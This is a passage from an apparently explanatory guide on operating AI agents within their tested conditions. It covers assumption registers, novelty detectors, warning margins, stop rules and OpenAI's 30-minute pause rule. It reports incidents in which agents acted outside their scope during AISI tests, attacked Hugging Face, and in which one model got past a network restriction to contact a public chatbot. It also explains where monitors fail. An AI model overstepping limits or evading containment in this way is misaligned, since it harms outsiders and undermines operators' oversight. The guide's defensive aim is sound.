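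Closing off internet access normally protects both outsiders and the tester, whose data an agent then cannot send elsewhere. AISI still had a sandbox that separated the agents from its own systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. It had no comparable protection in place for outsiders. The classifiers might have protected them to some extent, but AISI had removed those too. A substitute was available, since AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations. A list of approved sites might have covered the tool downloads, though it would have made the evaluation somewhat less realistic. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation, and it is adding monitoring that can block actions as they happen.

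Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but these figures are not failure rates for products. AISI says that the configurations it tested are not commercially available, and the agents' task was to attack something. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to conclude that it could solve the challenge only by going outside its scope. AISI says it cannot yet estimate how likely the behavior is elsewhere.

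The runs were not independent either. One agent left public messages, accounts and files that later agents found and reused, and most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by a single agent. The rate also varied widely between models. Mythos 5 accounts for nine of the ten runs, or 21% of the 43 it made. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounts for the other one, out of 35. The remaining five models had a clean record over 44 runs, but that is only about nine runs each. For nine clean runs, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 28%.

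Anthropic's July review found six harmful runs among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI's rate was nearly 2,000 times higher. Differences in model safety cannot explain most of that gap, since Mythos 5 was involved in both. Anthropic counted many runs in which a connection may not have been open, while AISI counted only runs in which one was always open. Neither set of runs resembles the mix of tasks that customers give a product.

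The owner of the coding agent would be in AISI's position if she opened an internet connection for the migration. She could replace part of the lost protection by limiting the connection to the one host the job needs. This would make it harder for customers' records to leave the company, but she would still need new tests.

### Assumptions that stop being true

AISI also says that it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. The judgment became outdated without anyone needing to change a setting, because the newer models could and would do things with the same connection that the earlier ones could not or would not.

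More often, the people change what they do. Safety researchers distinguish work as imagined, the job as managers and procedure writers believe it happens, from work as done, the job as people actually do it. The Danish researcher Erik Hollnagel popularised the terms. French-speaking ergonomists had earlier drawn a similar distinction between the task an employer prescribes and what the worker does. Work as done always differs somewhat from work as imagined, because no procedure covers every situation. Workers who want to put pressure on an employer without striking sometimes follow every rule exactly, which slows the work drastically.

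Most departures from procedure are sensible, which makes gradual ones hard to notice. Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that pressure to save money and effort gradually moves work towards the limit of what is safe. Each step seems harmless because the previous one was. People do not know exactly where the limit is, so an accident may be the first sign that they have crossed it.

Staffing that is adequate for one AI agent can easily become inadequate as more are added. Suppose the coding agent asks an engineer to approve a change six times an hour, and she needs three minutes to check each request properly. Reviewing one agent's requests takes 18 minutes of every hour. The company is pleased with the results and adds a second agent, then a third, which raises her review time to 54 minutes. With a fourth, she would need 72 minutes every hour. She would have to let requests pile up or approve some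 without reading them, and a busy engineer with colleagues waiting will probably do the latter. The runbook's statement that an engineer approves every change would still be correct, even if she no longer checked them all.

In this example, three decisions to add an agent weakened the approval step, though nobody intended to weaken it. Growth can also overload a deliberately cautious safeguard. This happened to the robotaxi operator Waymo during the San Francisco blackout, with a confirmation rule from its early deployment.

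Permissions tend to accumulate. For example, a job stops overnight because the agent cannot read a second database, and the on-call engineer grants access to get it running again. Once the job finishes, nobody has a reason to revisit the permission, because it causes no immediate trouble. After a year of such changes, the agent may be able to change half of the company's data, although its owner would still describe it as a database migration tool.

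Conditions outside the company change too. Irregular points out that people register new web domains all the time, so a fictional company name that is safe today may belong to a real business next month. It therefore recommends that testers recheck an evaluation before each run.

When practice departs from the runbook, Hollnagel and others argue that the staff's version is often better because it takes account of problems the runbook's writers did not foresee. An engineer who ignores an alarm that has been wrong forty times in a row may be using her time well. An owner who discovers a difference should therefore be as ready to change the procedure as the practice. For an evaluated system, the owner also has to check whether the tests covered the procedure or the practice. For example, if a tester read every request during the evaluation, the results do not support having an engineer read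 only half of them, even if she chooses that half sensibly.

### An assumption register

An assumption register lists the assumptions that a deployment depends on. Each entry gives the assumption, one person who owns it, a check that would show it to be false, how often the check runs, and what stops if the assumption fails. Four entries for the coding agent might look like this.

| Assumption | Owner | Check that would show it false | How often | What stops |
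|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has no internet access | Network engineer | A test program on the agent's own machine reaches an outside host | Before each job, then every ten minutes | The whole job; the engineer disconnects the machine |
| An engineer can respond within ten minutes at night | Head of the database team | An unannounced call goes unanswered for ten minutes | Once on every night with a job running | The agent pauses after the current table; no new overnight jobs |
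| Only one copy of the agent is running | Platform manager | A count of active sessions exceeds one | Every minute | Every copy pauses until the manager knows why there are two |
| The agent can change only the database it is migrating | Security engineer | The agent's actual permissions include one that is not on the approved list | Every hour and after any change | All writing by the agent, until the engineer removes the extra permission |

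The check has to be an observation that could show the assumed condition is false. A network diagram that shows no route to the internet is a poor check because it records what somebody intended to build. Trying to connect from the agent's machine tests the actual network. Similarly, the rota lists who should be awake at three in the morning, so checking that she is awake requires phoning her then.

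The owner of the assumption should be a named person with enough access to run the check. Anthropic and Irregular both had reason to care whether the test machines were offline, but neither discovered that they were online. When a supplier runs part of the system, the customer should keep the assumption in its own register and run its own check, even if the supplier has promised to do the same.

How often to check depends on how much harm can build up between checks. If an assumption is equally likely to fail at any moment, checking every T minutes leaves a failure undetected for T/2 minutes on average and T minutes at worst. Harm can then continue for as long as it takes to stop the work. Suppose the agent changes 500 records a minute and the company can repair up to 2,000 by hand. Checking every ten minutes could let through 5,000 altered records, which is too many. Checking every three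 minutes would let through at most 1,500 and leave one minute to stop the agent. Frequent checks are practical when a program runs them, but an engineer who is phoned every hour of the night will soon stop answering.

Owners are most tempted to leave the last column vague, because stopping is disruptive and the assumption usually fails at an inconvenient time. Without a clear entry, the network engineer who discovers an open connection halfway through the migration has to argue for a pause with people who want the job finished. The entry should also state which activities to stop. AISI stopped every related evaluation, including runs in which it had seen nothing wrong, because they shared conditions. The same reasoning supports pausing both copies of the coding agent when a second one appears.

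If the owner sets an assumption aside, she should keep its row and write beside it what the assumption was protecting and what will protect that instead. If she has no answer, the row should stay open. This takes a few minutes and would probably have exposed the gap at AISI, where nothing adequately protected outsiders once internet access was open and the classifiers were off.

A register helps only with assumptions that someone thought to write down, and even those can fail if the check is weak. Irregular recognised that an invented name might belong to a real company and searched for it, but not thoroughly enough. Anthropic, by contrast, says it had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that had no solution within its scope and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. The condition vector is a good place to start, because each row where the tests and the deployment appear to match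 is an assumption someone can check. For the migration, those rows are the model version, the tools and the number of copies. The owner should then add the assumptions behind the rows that differ, such as that the backup will restore, which she can test only by restoring it. Other organisations' accidents can also reveal assumptions to add. Anthropic began the review that exposed its open connections only because OpenAI had published an account of its own incident.

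## Detecting that a system has left its tested conditions

A condition check compares a measurable fact, such as task length or model version, with a declared limit. For example, a check in the assumption register will reveal a second copy of the coding agent within a minute, but only because somebody thought to list the number of copies. A novelty detector is meant to cover conditions nobody listed. It estimates how much a task, or the agent's behavior during it, differs from what the testers saw.

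Condition checks are the more dependable of the two. If the tests covered jobs of up to four hours, a job that runs longer has left the tested conditions. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) points out that engineers can verify and certify simple rules like this. But a rule can only check conditions that are measured. In the paper's experiment on landing aircraft, the declared conditions included clear daylight, but the images came with no record of the weather, so the check could cover only the aircraft's position and angle.

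### How a novelty detector works

A novelty detector gives each task a score, which should be higher for tasks less like the tested ones. For the coding agent, the score could be the share of its commands that never appeared in the tests. The owner collects a calibration set of tasks that she knows are within the tested conditions and did not use to design the score. She scores them and chooses a threshold that few of them exceed. The detector then flags any task that scores above it.

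With 999 calibration tasks, the threshold might be set at the 20th-highest score. If a new task is of the same kind as the calibration tasks, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking, so its chance of scoring above the threshold is 20 in 1,000, or 2%. The calibration tasks must not be ones that were used to develop the score, because those tend to look more familiar than new tasks and would make the threshold too low.

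This procedure controls only the rate of false alarms. A detector that scored tasks at random would also flag 2% of ordinary tasks, but it would catch only 2% of unfamiliar ones. To measure how many unfamiliar tasks a detector catches, the owner has to invent some and test it on them, and it may do worse on those she did not imagine.

### What detectors catch

Dario and colleagues tried three monitors on a vision model that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They tested the model on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that it had not seen in training, and the model made a mistake on 20.2% of the images. The first monitor, a condition check, used the limits on position and angle. The second, a novelty detector, measured four properties of each image, including brightness and the amount of edges, and flagged images with an extreme value for any of them. The researchers set its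 thresholds from the training images, without a separate calibration set. The third monitor looked for signs of failure by comparing the model's internal values with those that had accompanied correct answers.

| Monitor | Share of images rejected | Share of the model's mistakes caught |
|---|---|---|
| Condition check | 20.5% | 23% |
| Novelty detector | 19.1% | 20% |
| Failure detector | 10.6% | 20% |
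| All three | 40.8% | 48% |

The novelty detector was hardly better than chance at finding mistakes, since rejecting 19% of the images at random would have caught about 19% of the mistakes. The failure detector did about twice as well as chance. Together, the three monitors caught nearly half of the mistakes, but the correctly handled images they rejected made up 31% of the whole set. Dario and colleagues conclude that monitors which reject so many correct results are not ready for safety-critical systems.

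A novelty detector is meant to find unfamiliar inputs, which are not always the ones a model gets wrong. When researchers added a little random noise to the images, the detector flagged 99.8% of them, although the model still got about 68% of them right. When they added a moderate frosted-glass blur, the model's error rate rose to 38.6%, but the detector flagged only 19.4% of the images, almost the same share as before the blur. The detector's four properties evidently captured the noise much better than the blur.

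The researchers chose a simple detector to illustrate the idea, and more elaborate ones exist. Its error rates on images are weak evidence about how it would perform with coding agents. But anyone selling a novelty detector for agents should be able to provide the same two columns of figures, and a buyer should compare them with the results of random rejection.

### A model's own uncertainty

A language model can also output a confidence level for an answer, such as 90%. These confidence levels are calibrated if, for example, the model succeeds on about 90% of the tasks for which it reports 90% confidence. Calibration alone doesn't identify unfamiliar tasks. An agent that succeeds on 95% of its tasks and reports 95% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help an engineer choose which tasks to check.

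An agent's confidence is a useful signal if it falls on the tasks the agent is about to get wrong. The owner can measure this on tasks with known results by setting a confidence threshold, then counting the failures it catches and the successes it wrongly flags. Good figures on familiar tasks may still not hold for unfamiliar ones, where the agent has less basis for judging itself. Dario and colleagues note that neural networks are often too confident when they are wrong. Anthropic's models also accepted that real companies' systems were part of an exercise.

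The engineer has a good reason to look if the coding agent reports being unsure whether a table is safe to change, but she should still make every check she had planned if it reports being sure.

### The base-rate problem

Suppose the company now gives the agent 10,000 small tasks a day and 0.1% of them, or ten, fall outside the tested conditions. A detector catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On an average day it raises about 209 alerts, 9.5 real and 199.8 false, so fewer than one in twenty is real. If each alert takes ten minutes to review, the company needs about 35 hours of review a day.

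These error rates are good, but ordinary tasks outnumber unfamiliar ones by 999 to one, so most alerts are false even though the detector wrongly flags only a small share of ordinary tasks. For half of the alerts to be real, the detector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one ordinary task in a thousand while still catching as many unfamiliar ones.

The owner can raise the threshold to reduce the workload, but she will miss more unfamiliar tasks. The table assumes that the scores of ordinary and unfamiliar tasks follow bell curves of equal width, and that the detector performs as described above at the 2% setting.

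| Ordinary tasks flagged | Unfamiliar tasks caught | Alerts a day | Unfamiliar tasks missed in 30 days | Review time a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 98% | 509 | 6 | 85 hours |
| 2% | 95% | 209 | 15 | 35 hours |
| 0.5% | 87% | 59 | 39 | 10 hours |
| 0.1% | 73% | 17 | 81 | 3 hours |

The best setting depends on how much damage a missed case does. If the damage takes an hour to repair, the last row is clearly better than the first. If a missed case could destroy a customer's records, the company might pay for 35 hours of review, or decide that the agent should not do such tasks at all. *Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats a threshold as a trade-off among missed cases, false alarms, delay and the workload of human reviewers. An owner who sets the threshold without considering how many alerts reviewers can handle has probably made that trade-off by accident,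 because people who face 209 alerts and have time for 60 will skip or skim the rest.

She also doesn't know that 0.1% of tasks are unfamiliar. If only one task in 10,000 were unfamiliar, the detector would still raise about 201 alerts a day, so she can learn very little from the total about how often the agent leaves its tested conditions.

### Monitoring in aviation and elsewhere

A concept paper on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) (Issue 02, 2024) sets out the monitoring the agency anticipates asking for. The agency says the paper is not yet definitive guidance. Under its objectives, a system should be able to monitor whether its inputs are within the operational design domain and its outputs are within the expected performance limits. It should also indicate its confidence, based on measurement or a quantified uncertainty, and monitor whether that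 confidence stays at the specified level.

EASA wants systems to monitor the distribution of their inputs as well as their range. Suppose that 2% of an aircraft's test landings were in low sun, and that an airline then flies the aircraft on a route where 60% of landings are. Every landing passes the range check because low sun is a permitted condition. But the mix of landings has changed, so the failure rate from the tests may no longer apply. Only a comparison over many flights would reveal the change. EASA therefore asks for records that let people follow long-term trends and reconstruct the order of inputs and outputs around any deviation.

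A monitor that only detects when a system leaves its domain will miss untested gaps inside it. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), EASA asks for evidence that there are no such gaps, and suggests dividing the domain into small boxes and checking how much data each contains. This becomes very difficult as the number of conditions grows. Werner (2026) writes in *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* that the agency gives only limited guidance on translating operating assumptions for a whole system into requirements for its AI component. For example, a vision model's developers have to turn "no fog", a condition a pilot understands, into something a monitor can measure.

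In November 2025, EASA opened a three-month consultation on its first proposal for formal AI rules, and it plans a second proposal for 2026, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025).

In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta of the German Aerospace Center (DLR) interpret certification guidance as requiring operators to monitor environmental conditions during flight and check that they match the training distribution. Their framework for meeting this requirement describes the domain once, in terms such as altitude, lighting, weather and permitted area, and uses that description to generate both simulated test scenarios and monitoring rules. This is a good idea because it keeps the tests and the monitor from being based on different definitions of a condition such as fog. Some of the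 scenarios are at the edges of the domain, where a monitor is most likely to be wrong.

Operators in other fields have less information to work with. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), which NIST published in March as AI 800-4, draws on three workshops held in 2025 and on 87 papers. The workshops drew about 200 outside experts and specialists from more than ten federal agencies. Participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines for the systems they were monitoring, and wanted thresholds for deviation that would trigger a review. They also had trouble detecting gradual changes in performance and combining logs from systems spread across many machines. One said that people ignore the uncertainty in monitoring results. Another said it was unclear what the plan was after a monitor detected an anomaly.

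The NIST report records what practitioners find difficult and does not measure how well any monitor works. It is still a useful warning to the coding agent's owner, who cannot tell whether a score is unusual without a baseline. If she buys a monitoring product, she should ask which tasks the supplier used to set its thresholds. If they were another company's tasks, the advertised false-alarm rate may not apply to her agent's work.

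### Warning margins

If the coding agent's owner acts only when the four-hour limit arrives, she will act too late. A check that runs every ten minutes can be ten minutes late, the engineer may need another ten to respond, and the agent may take 15 more to finish its current table. The warning therefore has to come 35 minutes early, after three hours and 25 minutes. In general,

margin = rate of change × (time to detect + time to respond + time to reach a safe state)

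Suppose developers have tested a drone in visibility down to 1,000 metres. If fog is reducing visibility by 100 metres a minute and the drone needs five minutes in all to detect the change and land, the warning should come at 1,500 metres. If the fog thickens twice as fast, the warning should come at 2,000 metres.

A limit may also have to change when the system itself deteriorates. *Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024), a presentation from the German Aerospace Center, gives the example of a vehicle that can brake with a force of 3 kilonewtons but may enter only situations that need up to 2 kilonewtons. If a fault reduces its braking force to 1.5 kilonewtons, the 2-kilonewton limit exceeds what the vehicle can do. The permitted domain then shrinks to situations that need no more than 0.98 kilonewtons, which restores a margin.

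Margins reduce the amount of useful work a system can do. The 35-minute margin takes up about 15% of the agent's tested running time, though checking every minute would recover nine minutes of it. Dai and colleagues suggest a graded response. Crossing a threshold first restricts the system's actions, continued breaches make it work more conservatively, and a lasting high-risk state requires a person's authorisation. They report no experiments, but the idea reduces the work lost to early warnings because the first response can be mild. For example, the agent could stop starting new tables at three hours and 25 minutes.

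*Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes* (Odinokov and Yavorskiy, 2026) proposes that robots and vehicles continuously estimate how close they are to a safety limit, so that they can slow down before reaching it. Odinokov and Yavorskiy work at a company in the field and are still building a prototype. Their method would suit conditions that change gradually. A model version or a permission changes all at once, so a monitor cannot detect the system nearing a limit. The system should check such changes before they take effect and block any that fail.

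### Departures that no single action reveals

A job as a whole can be abnormal even when each step looks ordinary. Suppose the coding agent deleted about 20 duplicate records per batch in its tests, and the owner set an alarm at 100 per batch. In the live database, the agent deletes 50 per batch. No batch triggers the alarm, but after 100 batches the agent has deleted 5,000 records, compared with about 2,000 at the rate seen in testing.

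A cumulative sum, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, would catch this much earlier. After each batch, the monitor subtracts an allowance, here 30, from the number of deletions and adds the result to a running total that cannot fall below zero. The total stays at zero at 20 deletions a batch, but at 50 it rises by 20 each time and passes an alarm level of 200 on the eleventh batch, after 550 deletions. However, someone must choose which quantity to add up, and an agent can depart from its tests in ways that no running total includes. OpenAI, for example, now monitors whole sequences of its agents' actions.

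Patterns can also appear across tasks. In the base-rate example, if the tasks are independent, chance alone would move the daily number of alerts by about 14 either way. A day with more than 250 alerts would be very unusual, and about 45 additional unfamiliar tasks would be enough to cause one. The owner might not be able to tell which alerts were real, but she would know to look for something that had changed, such as a new type of customer.

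Other departures can be detected only later. If the agent misreads a date format, the migrated records may look normal until the company sends its invoices at the end of the month. Rao and colleagues report that the correct answers needed to check a live system often arrive late, cost a lot or never become available.

### What a procedure can assume about detection

A procedure can rely on a condition check if someone has tested the check by making the condition false. For example, to test a check that only one copy of an agent is running, the owner could start a second copy and confirm that both pause. Once the check passes this test, the procedure can use it to trigger an automatic stop.

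Novelty alerts work better for deciding which tasks people review first. In the base-rate example, a flagged task has about a 4.5% chance of being unfamiliar, compared with 0.1% for a task chosen at random. Flagged tasks are therefore worth reviewing, but stopping all of them would interrupt about 200 ordinary tasks a day. Operators also can't treat the absence of an alert as evidence that a task was within the tested conditions, because an unfamiliar task may score low for the same reason that nobody thought to test it.

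The owner also cannot easily find out how much the detector misses. In the example, it leaves nearly 20,000 tasks unflagged every two days, and one of them is unfamiliar. If she reviewed 50 unflagged tasks a day at random, she would need more than a year, on average, to find one it had missed. Planting tasks she already knows are unfamiliar is much quicker. If the detector catches all of 60 independent planted tasks, the 95% upper bound on its miss rate is about 5%, but only for the kinds of task she planted.

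For departures that detectors miss, the procedure needs limits that take effect without an alert. For example, database credentials can expire after four hours whether or not a detector has flagged a problem. A warning 35 minutes before they expire can prevent a table from being left half-migrated.

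## What a runbook should say about cases it does not foresee

The runbook needs a rule for cases that none of its other entries fits. The owner can write instructions for problems she foresees. For example, expiring credentials will stop the coding agent after four hours, but they may also leave the on-call engineer with a partly migrated database. The owner will not foresee every problem, though, because her list of operating conditions is probably incomplete and has too many combinations to test.

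### The parts of the rule

The rule has eight parts: a trigger, an immediate action, a fallback, a decision-maker, a deadline for the decision, an outcome if no decision is made by then, the evidence to keep, and the conditions for closing the case.

A tired engineer has to be able to recognise the trigger. "Anything unusual" is a poor trigger because engineers will often disagree about what is unusual. Better triggers are a failed condition check, or five minutes of searching the runbook without finding an entry that fits. The engineer then takes the immediate action, which should take a minute or two and not require understanding the cause or getting anyone's permission. For the coding agent, this could be preventing it from starting another table. The fallback takes longer and determines the state in which the task waits.

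The runbook should name the role that decides what happens next, and a deputy in case that person is asleep or ill. In some products the user decides. When OpenAI's monitoring tools pause a long-running session, the user can review the case and decide whether the model continues, according to IT Brief New Zealand. This is reasonable if a mistake would mainly waste the user's time, but less so for the migration, where an engineer who wants to finish the job would be deciding for customers whose orders are at risk.

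The time allowed for a decision depends on how long the fallback state stays safe. If a partly migrated database can handle traffic at night but not during the morning rush, someone has to decide before morning. The runbook must also specify what happens if nobody responds by the deadline. Otherwise the system will probably continue what it was doing without approval.

Operators should save the logs, settings and state of the data before anyone restarts the system, because a restart can erase them. The conditions for closing, which must be met before the system returns to normal work, should be testable. For example, before OpenAI redeployed a long-running model, it replayed a small set of internal episodes in which the model had misbehaved, with new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity.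 A replay like this has a definite result, though a few old episodes are weak evidence about new kinds of misbehavior.

### The argument for stopping by default

The simplest rule for unlisted cases is to stop the system every time. The argument for it has three premises:

1. The risk of continuing is unknown, because nobody has tested the system in these conditions.
2. Stopping is safe.
3. The delay costs less than the harm that continuing could cause.

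The risk of continuing is usually unknown, but that does not make it high. The engineer may also know something useful, such as that the agent moved a similar table without trouble an hour earlier. The more serious difficulty is that the risk of stopping is usually unknown too, because if nobody has tested the agent in these conditions, probably nobody has tested interrupting it in them either.

Stopping is worthwhile if p × H > D, where p is the probability that continuing causes the harm, H is the cost of the harm and D is the cost of the delay. If waiting until morning costs $2,000 in staff time and a ruined table costs $50,000 in lost orders, stopping is worthwhile when the probability of ruining a table is above 4%. The engineer can't estimate that probability accurately, but outside the tested conditions she will rarely have good reason to think it is below 4%, so for a single overnight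 job it is sound to assume that the delay costs less than the expected harm.

It weakens when stops are frequent. The novelty detector in the earlier example wrongly flagged about 200 ordinary tasks a day and caught 9.5 unfamiliar ones. If every flag stopped a task and each needless stop cost $100, needless stops would cost the company about $20,000 a day. To justify this, each unfamiliar task the detector caught would have to save more than $2,100 on average. The premise fails entirely where delay itself causes the harm, as with software that dispatches ambulances.

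The premise that stopping is safe has the most exceptions. A driverless car might lose a camera as it approaches a junction. If it has not yet crossed the stop line, it should stop there, where other drivers expect cars to wait. If it is already in the middle of the junction, stopping would block other traffic and perhaps a fire engine. The far side may be only three seconds away, and the car should continue to it if enough sensors still work. But if the steering has also failed, the car should brake where it is.

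The database migration has similar points. Suppose the agent moves each batch of orders by deleting it from the old database and then writing it to the new one. Stopping between batches does no damage, but stopping after the deletion and before the write leaves the orders in neither database. Databases can usually protect against this with transactions, groups of changes that take effect together or not at all, but an ordinary transaction cannot span two databases. The agent may also have locked a table to keep other programs from changing it. If the lock remains after the agent stops, customers cannot place orders until someone finds and releases it.

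Restarting a system can cause trouble even when stopping it was harmless. OpenAI describes a service disruption of about 30 minutes that followed such a stop. A protective mechanism had paused part of the system that assigns computing capacity to its models, while other programs kept queuing changes based on increasingly outdated information. When the pause ended, all of the changes ran at once and took several of the programs that run the models out of service. A stop therefore has to include whatever feeds work to the system, or the runbook needs a step for clearing the queue before a restart.

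### Choosing an end state for each phase

A better rule is to fix in advance, for each phase of a task, the least risky state that the task can still reach. In driving automation, such a state is a minimal risk condition. Its risk includes the risk of getting there and the cost of waiting there:

risk of an end state = expected harm on the way + (cost per minute of waiting × minutes until someone resolves the case)

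For the migration, suppose the agent copies a table to the new database and then switches customers over to the copy. Nobody can place an order during the switch, which takes a few minutes and costs the company $500 a minute. Halfway through a switch, one of the owner's checks fails, and she has three options.

| Option | Cost of waiting or finishing | Expected cost of a ruined table | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
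| Halt until an engineer has understood the problem | 30 minutes, $15,000 | None | $15,000 |
| Let the agent finish the switch | 2 minutes, $1,000 | 5% of $50,000, or $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Run a script that returns customers to the old copy | 4 minutes, $2,000 | 1% of $50,000, or $500 | $2,500 |

Returning customers to the old copy is the best option, and halting is by far the worst. The probabilities are guesses, but the comparison does not need accurate ones. Letting the agent finish is better than halting unless the chance that it ruins the table is above 28%. If the check failed because the agent was visibly corrupting records, the chance might well be higher, and the engineer should halt the agent if the script is unavailable. The rule should rank the end states because the failure that triggers it may also make the best one impossible.

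While the agent is still copying a table, customers are using the old copy and nothing depends on the new one. Halting at once is therefore the least risky choice, and the engineer can discard the partial copy. In this phase, the better rule leads to the same action as stopping by default, except that the owner has checked that the action is safe.

Sometimes the engineer won't be able to tell which phase the agent is in. The rule should then specify one action that is tolerable in every phase. Returning customers to the old database is a good candidate if the agent deletes nothing there until the whole migration is finished and checked, and if a separate program keeps copying new orders back to it. This takes more storage and some engineering work, but it lets the company return to a safe state at any point in the night, which is worth more than a cleverer recovery procedure.

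The rule assumes that a task has phases, but an AI agent often chooses its own steps, so the agent's owner can define the phases by what the agent is able to affect. The agent can halt at any moment while it is only reading or is writing in its own workspace. Once it starts changing systems that other people rely on, it needs an end state that someone has already worked out and a tested procedure for reaching it. That procedure should not depend on the agent, because the engineer has just stopped trusting it.

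### A systems-safety study of internal coding agents

Safety engineers have methods for finding commands, such as a stop, that are dangerous when given at the wrong moment. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) applied three of these methods to the coding agents that an AI laboratory uses internally. They analysed a generic laboratory rather than a real one, and based it on the published safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, other company documents, and American and European law.

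Analysts use Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) to check a description of how an organisation means to control something for missing roles, missing feedback and inconsistent responsibilities. In Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), they take each command, such as killing an agent's session, and consider how it could be dangerous to omit it, give it needlessly, give it too early or too late, or keep it up for the wrong length of time. They then work out what could cause each error. With Hollnagel's Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM), they look for ways ordinary variations in people's work can combine to cause harm even though nothing has broken.

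The researchers used STPA to derive a requirement that is close to a rule for unlisted cases. If an agent is working on a problem beyond its "validated operational profile", which is roughly the evaluated envelope, the system must detect this and either halt the task or move it to a degraded mode under closer oversight until someone reassigns the task or validates the profile for the new scope. If the agent has already done damage, the organisation must set aside everything the agent produced outside the profile, then redo that work independently or check it by hand.

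The degraded mode is a valuable alternative to halting. The coding agent could, for example, move one table at a time and wait for an engineer to approve each. But this requires closer oversight, which one on-call engineer at three in the morning probably cannot provide, so the choice then is likely to be a halt. The requirement also does not define a halt, though other parts of the analysis partly do. The researchers list killing an agent that is operating normally as an unsafe command, and say it could, among other things, interrupt an operation between its destructive and constructive steps or leave locks held on shared resources. The halted migration goes wrong in these two ways. The researchers separately require that the laboratory be able to roll back or shut down safely at any point.

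Much of the study concerns delay. A safety team's command to kill an agent's session may work, but only after the agent has done harm. This can happen because the warning was queued or lost on its way to the team, or because the team understood the problem immediately but had to follow a decision procedure that took too long. Carlucci and colleagues also describe a controller who knows the safe action but would face personal or organisational consequences for taking it. An engineer who halts her employer's most visible project at night is in that position, so a runbook should state that nobody will hold a stop against her if she followed the runbook.

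The published descriptions the researchers used put the time between an agent's action and human review at around 30 minutes. They require a laboratory to slow an agent down or hold back its output if it acts faster than people can intervene. The coding agent changes 500 records a minute, so it would change 15,000 in half an hour, but the company can repair only 2,000 by hand. To stay within that limit, the agent would have to slow to about 67 records a minute, which would stretch the 12-hour job to 90 hours. Holding back the output is more practical, because the agent can copy at full speed if customers do not use a copy until a reviewer has approved it.

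Carlucci and colleagues used STECA to find about 50 gaps and inconsistencies in the published frameworks, many of them about who has authority. The documents describe a laboratory as able to pause, restrict or reroute a model's use when confidence in it drops, but do not specify whose job that is. The researchers conclude that the frameworks name an executive who may expand deployment, by authorising temporary internal use before a full audit, but no one with authority to reduce it.

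This finding applies only to the power to narrow the use of a model that is already running, which is the power a runbook needs. The documents do not name anyone who holds it, although the study's list of roles gives the same executive authority over "scaling decisions", which include restricting the scope of deployment. The researchers note that laboratories may have assigned the power internally without publishing the fact. For the coding agent, the owner should reverse the imbalance by letting the on-call engineer stop the agent without asking anyone and requiring someone more senior to approve its continuing.

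The results are hypotheses about what could go wrong, with no estimates of how often it does. The researchers did not rank the hazards because they had no operational data. FRAM in particular is meant for observing work as it is actually done, but they had only documents about work as imagined. A language model generated about 250 of the STPA scenarios, and a second instance of the model sorted them into roughly 30 types. Other analysts could reasonably have produced a different set.

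### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

On 18 August 2026, after its agents had attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI published a rule for what happens when staff cannot decide. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which detectors first inspect a model's internal activity at every token (piece of text) it produces. They pass suspicious cases to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging concerning activity.

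If the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary, it sends a highest-priority alert to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes the rule more broadly, with any alert about concerning activity starting the 30 minutes.

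OpenAI requires the monitoring for all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. For Astra, a more capable model, it extended the monitoring to all tool use. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

The rule's main strength is that doubt leads to a pause. Before the attack, on-call staff had decided that an evaluation did not need to be stopped, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A month earlier, an internal team had seen agents using the internet when they were not allowed to. OpenAI later acknowledged that some of the early signals could have led to a faster response. The August rule requires staff to pause unless they can show that nothing is wrong, so they cannot continue just because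 they are unconvinced that something is.

The rule still has two weaknesses as a model for other runbooks. The activity continues while the teams investigate, so up to an hour can pass between the first sign of trouble and the pause. That may be acceptable for a training run in a well-isolated environment, but the coding agent could change 30,000 records in that time. Its runbook should require moving it to a safe state before people investigate. OpenAI's description also gives three teams a shared duty to pause. Carlucci and colleagues list this as a hazard, since each team may assume that another is dealing with the problem.

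### The failed stop of 20 September 2026

On 20 September, a month after OpenAI published the rule, an alert worked but the stop failed when an internal research model got past a network restriction and contacted a public chatbot. The model was in training on a task that required it to find obscure information offline. It sent the chatbot a test question and then 18 requests for help with the task, as NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports from OpenAI's account. Kahn (2026) notes in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that this was the first unauthorised internet access by its models that OpenAI had reported since announcing the August measures.

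OpenAI's incident report is the source of the timeline, which TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* relay in the same way:

- The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes.
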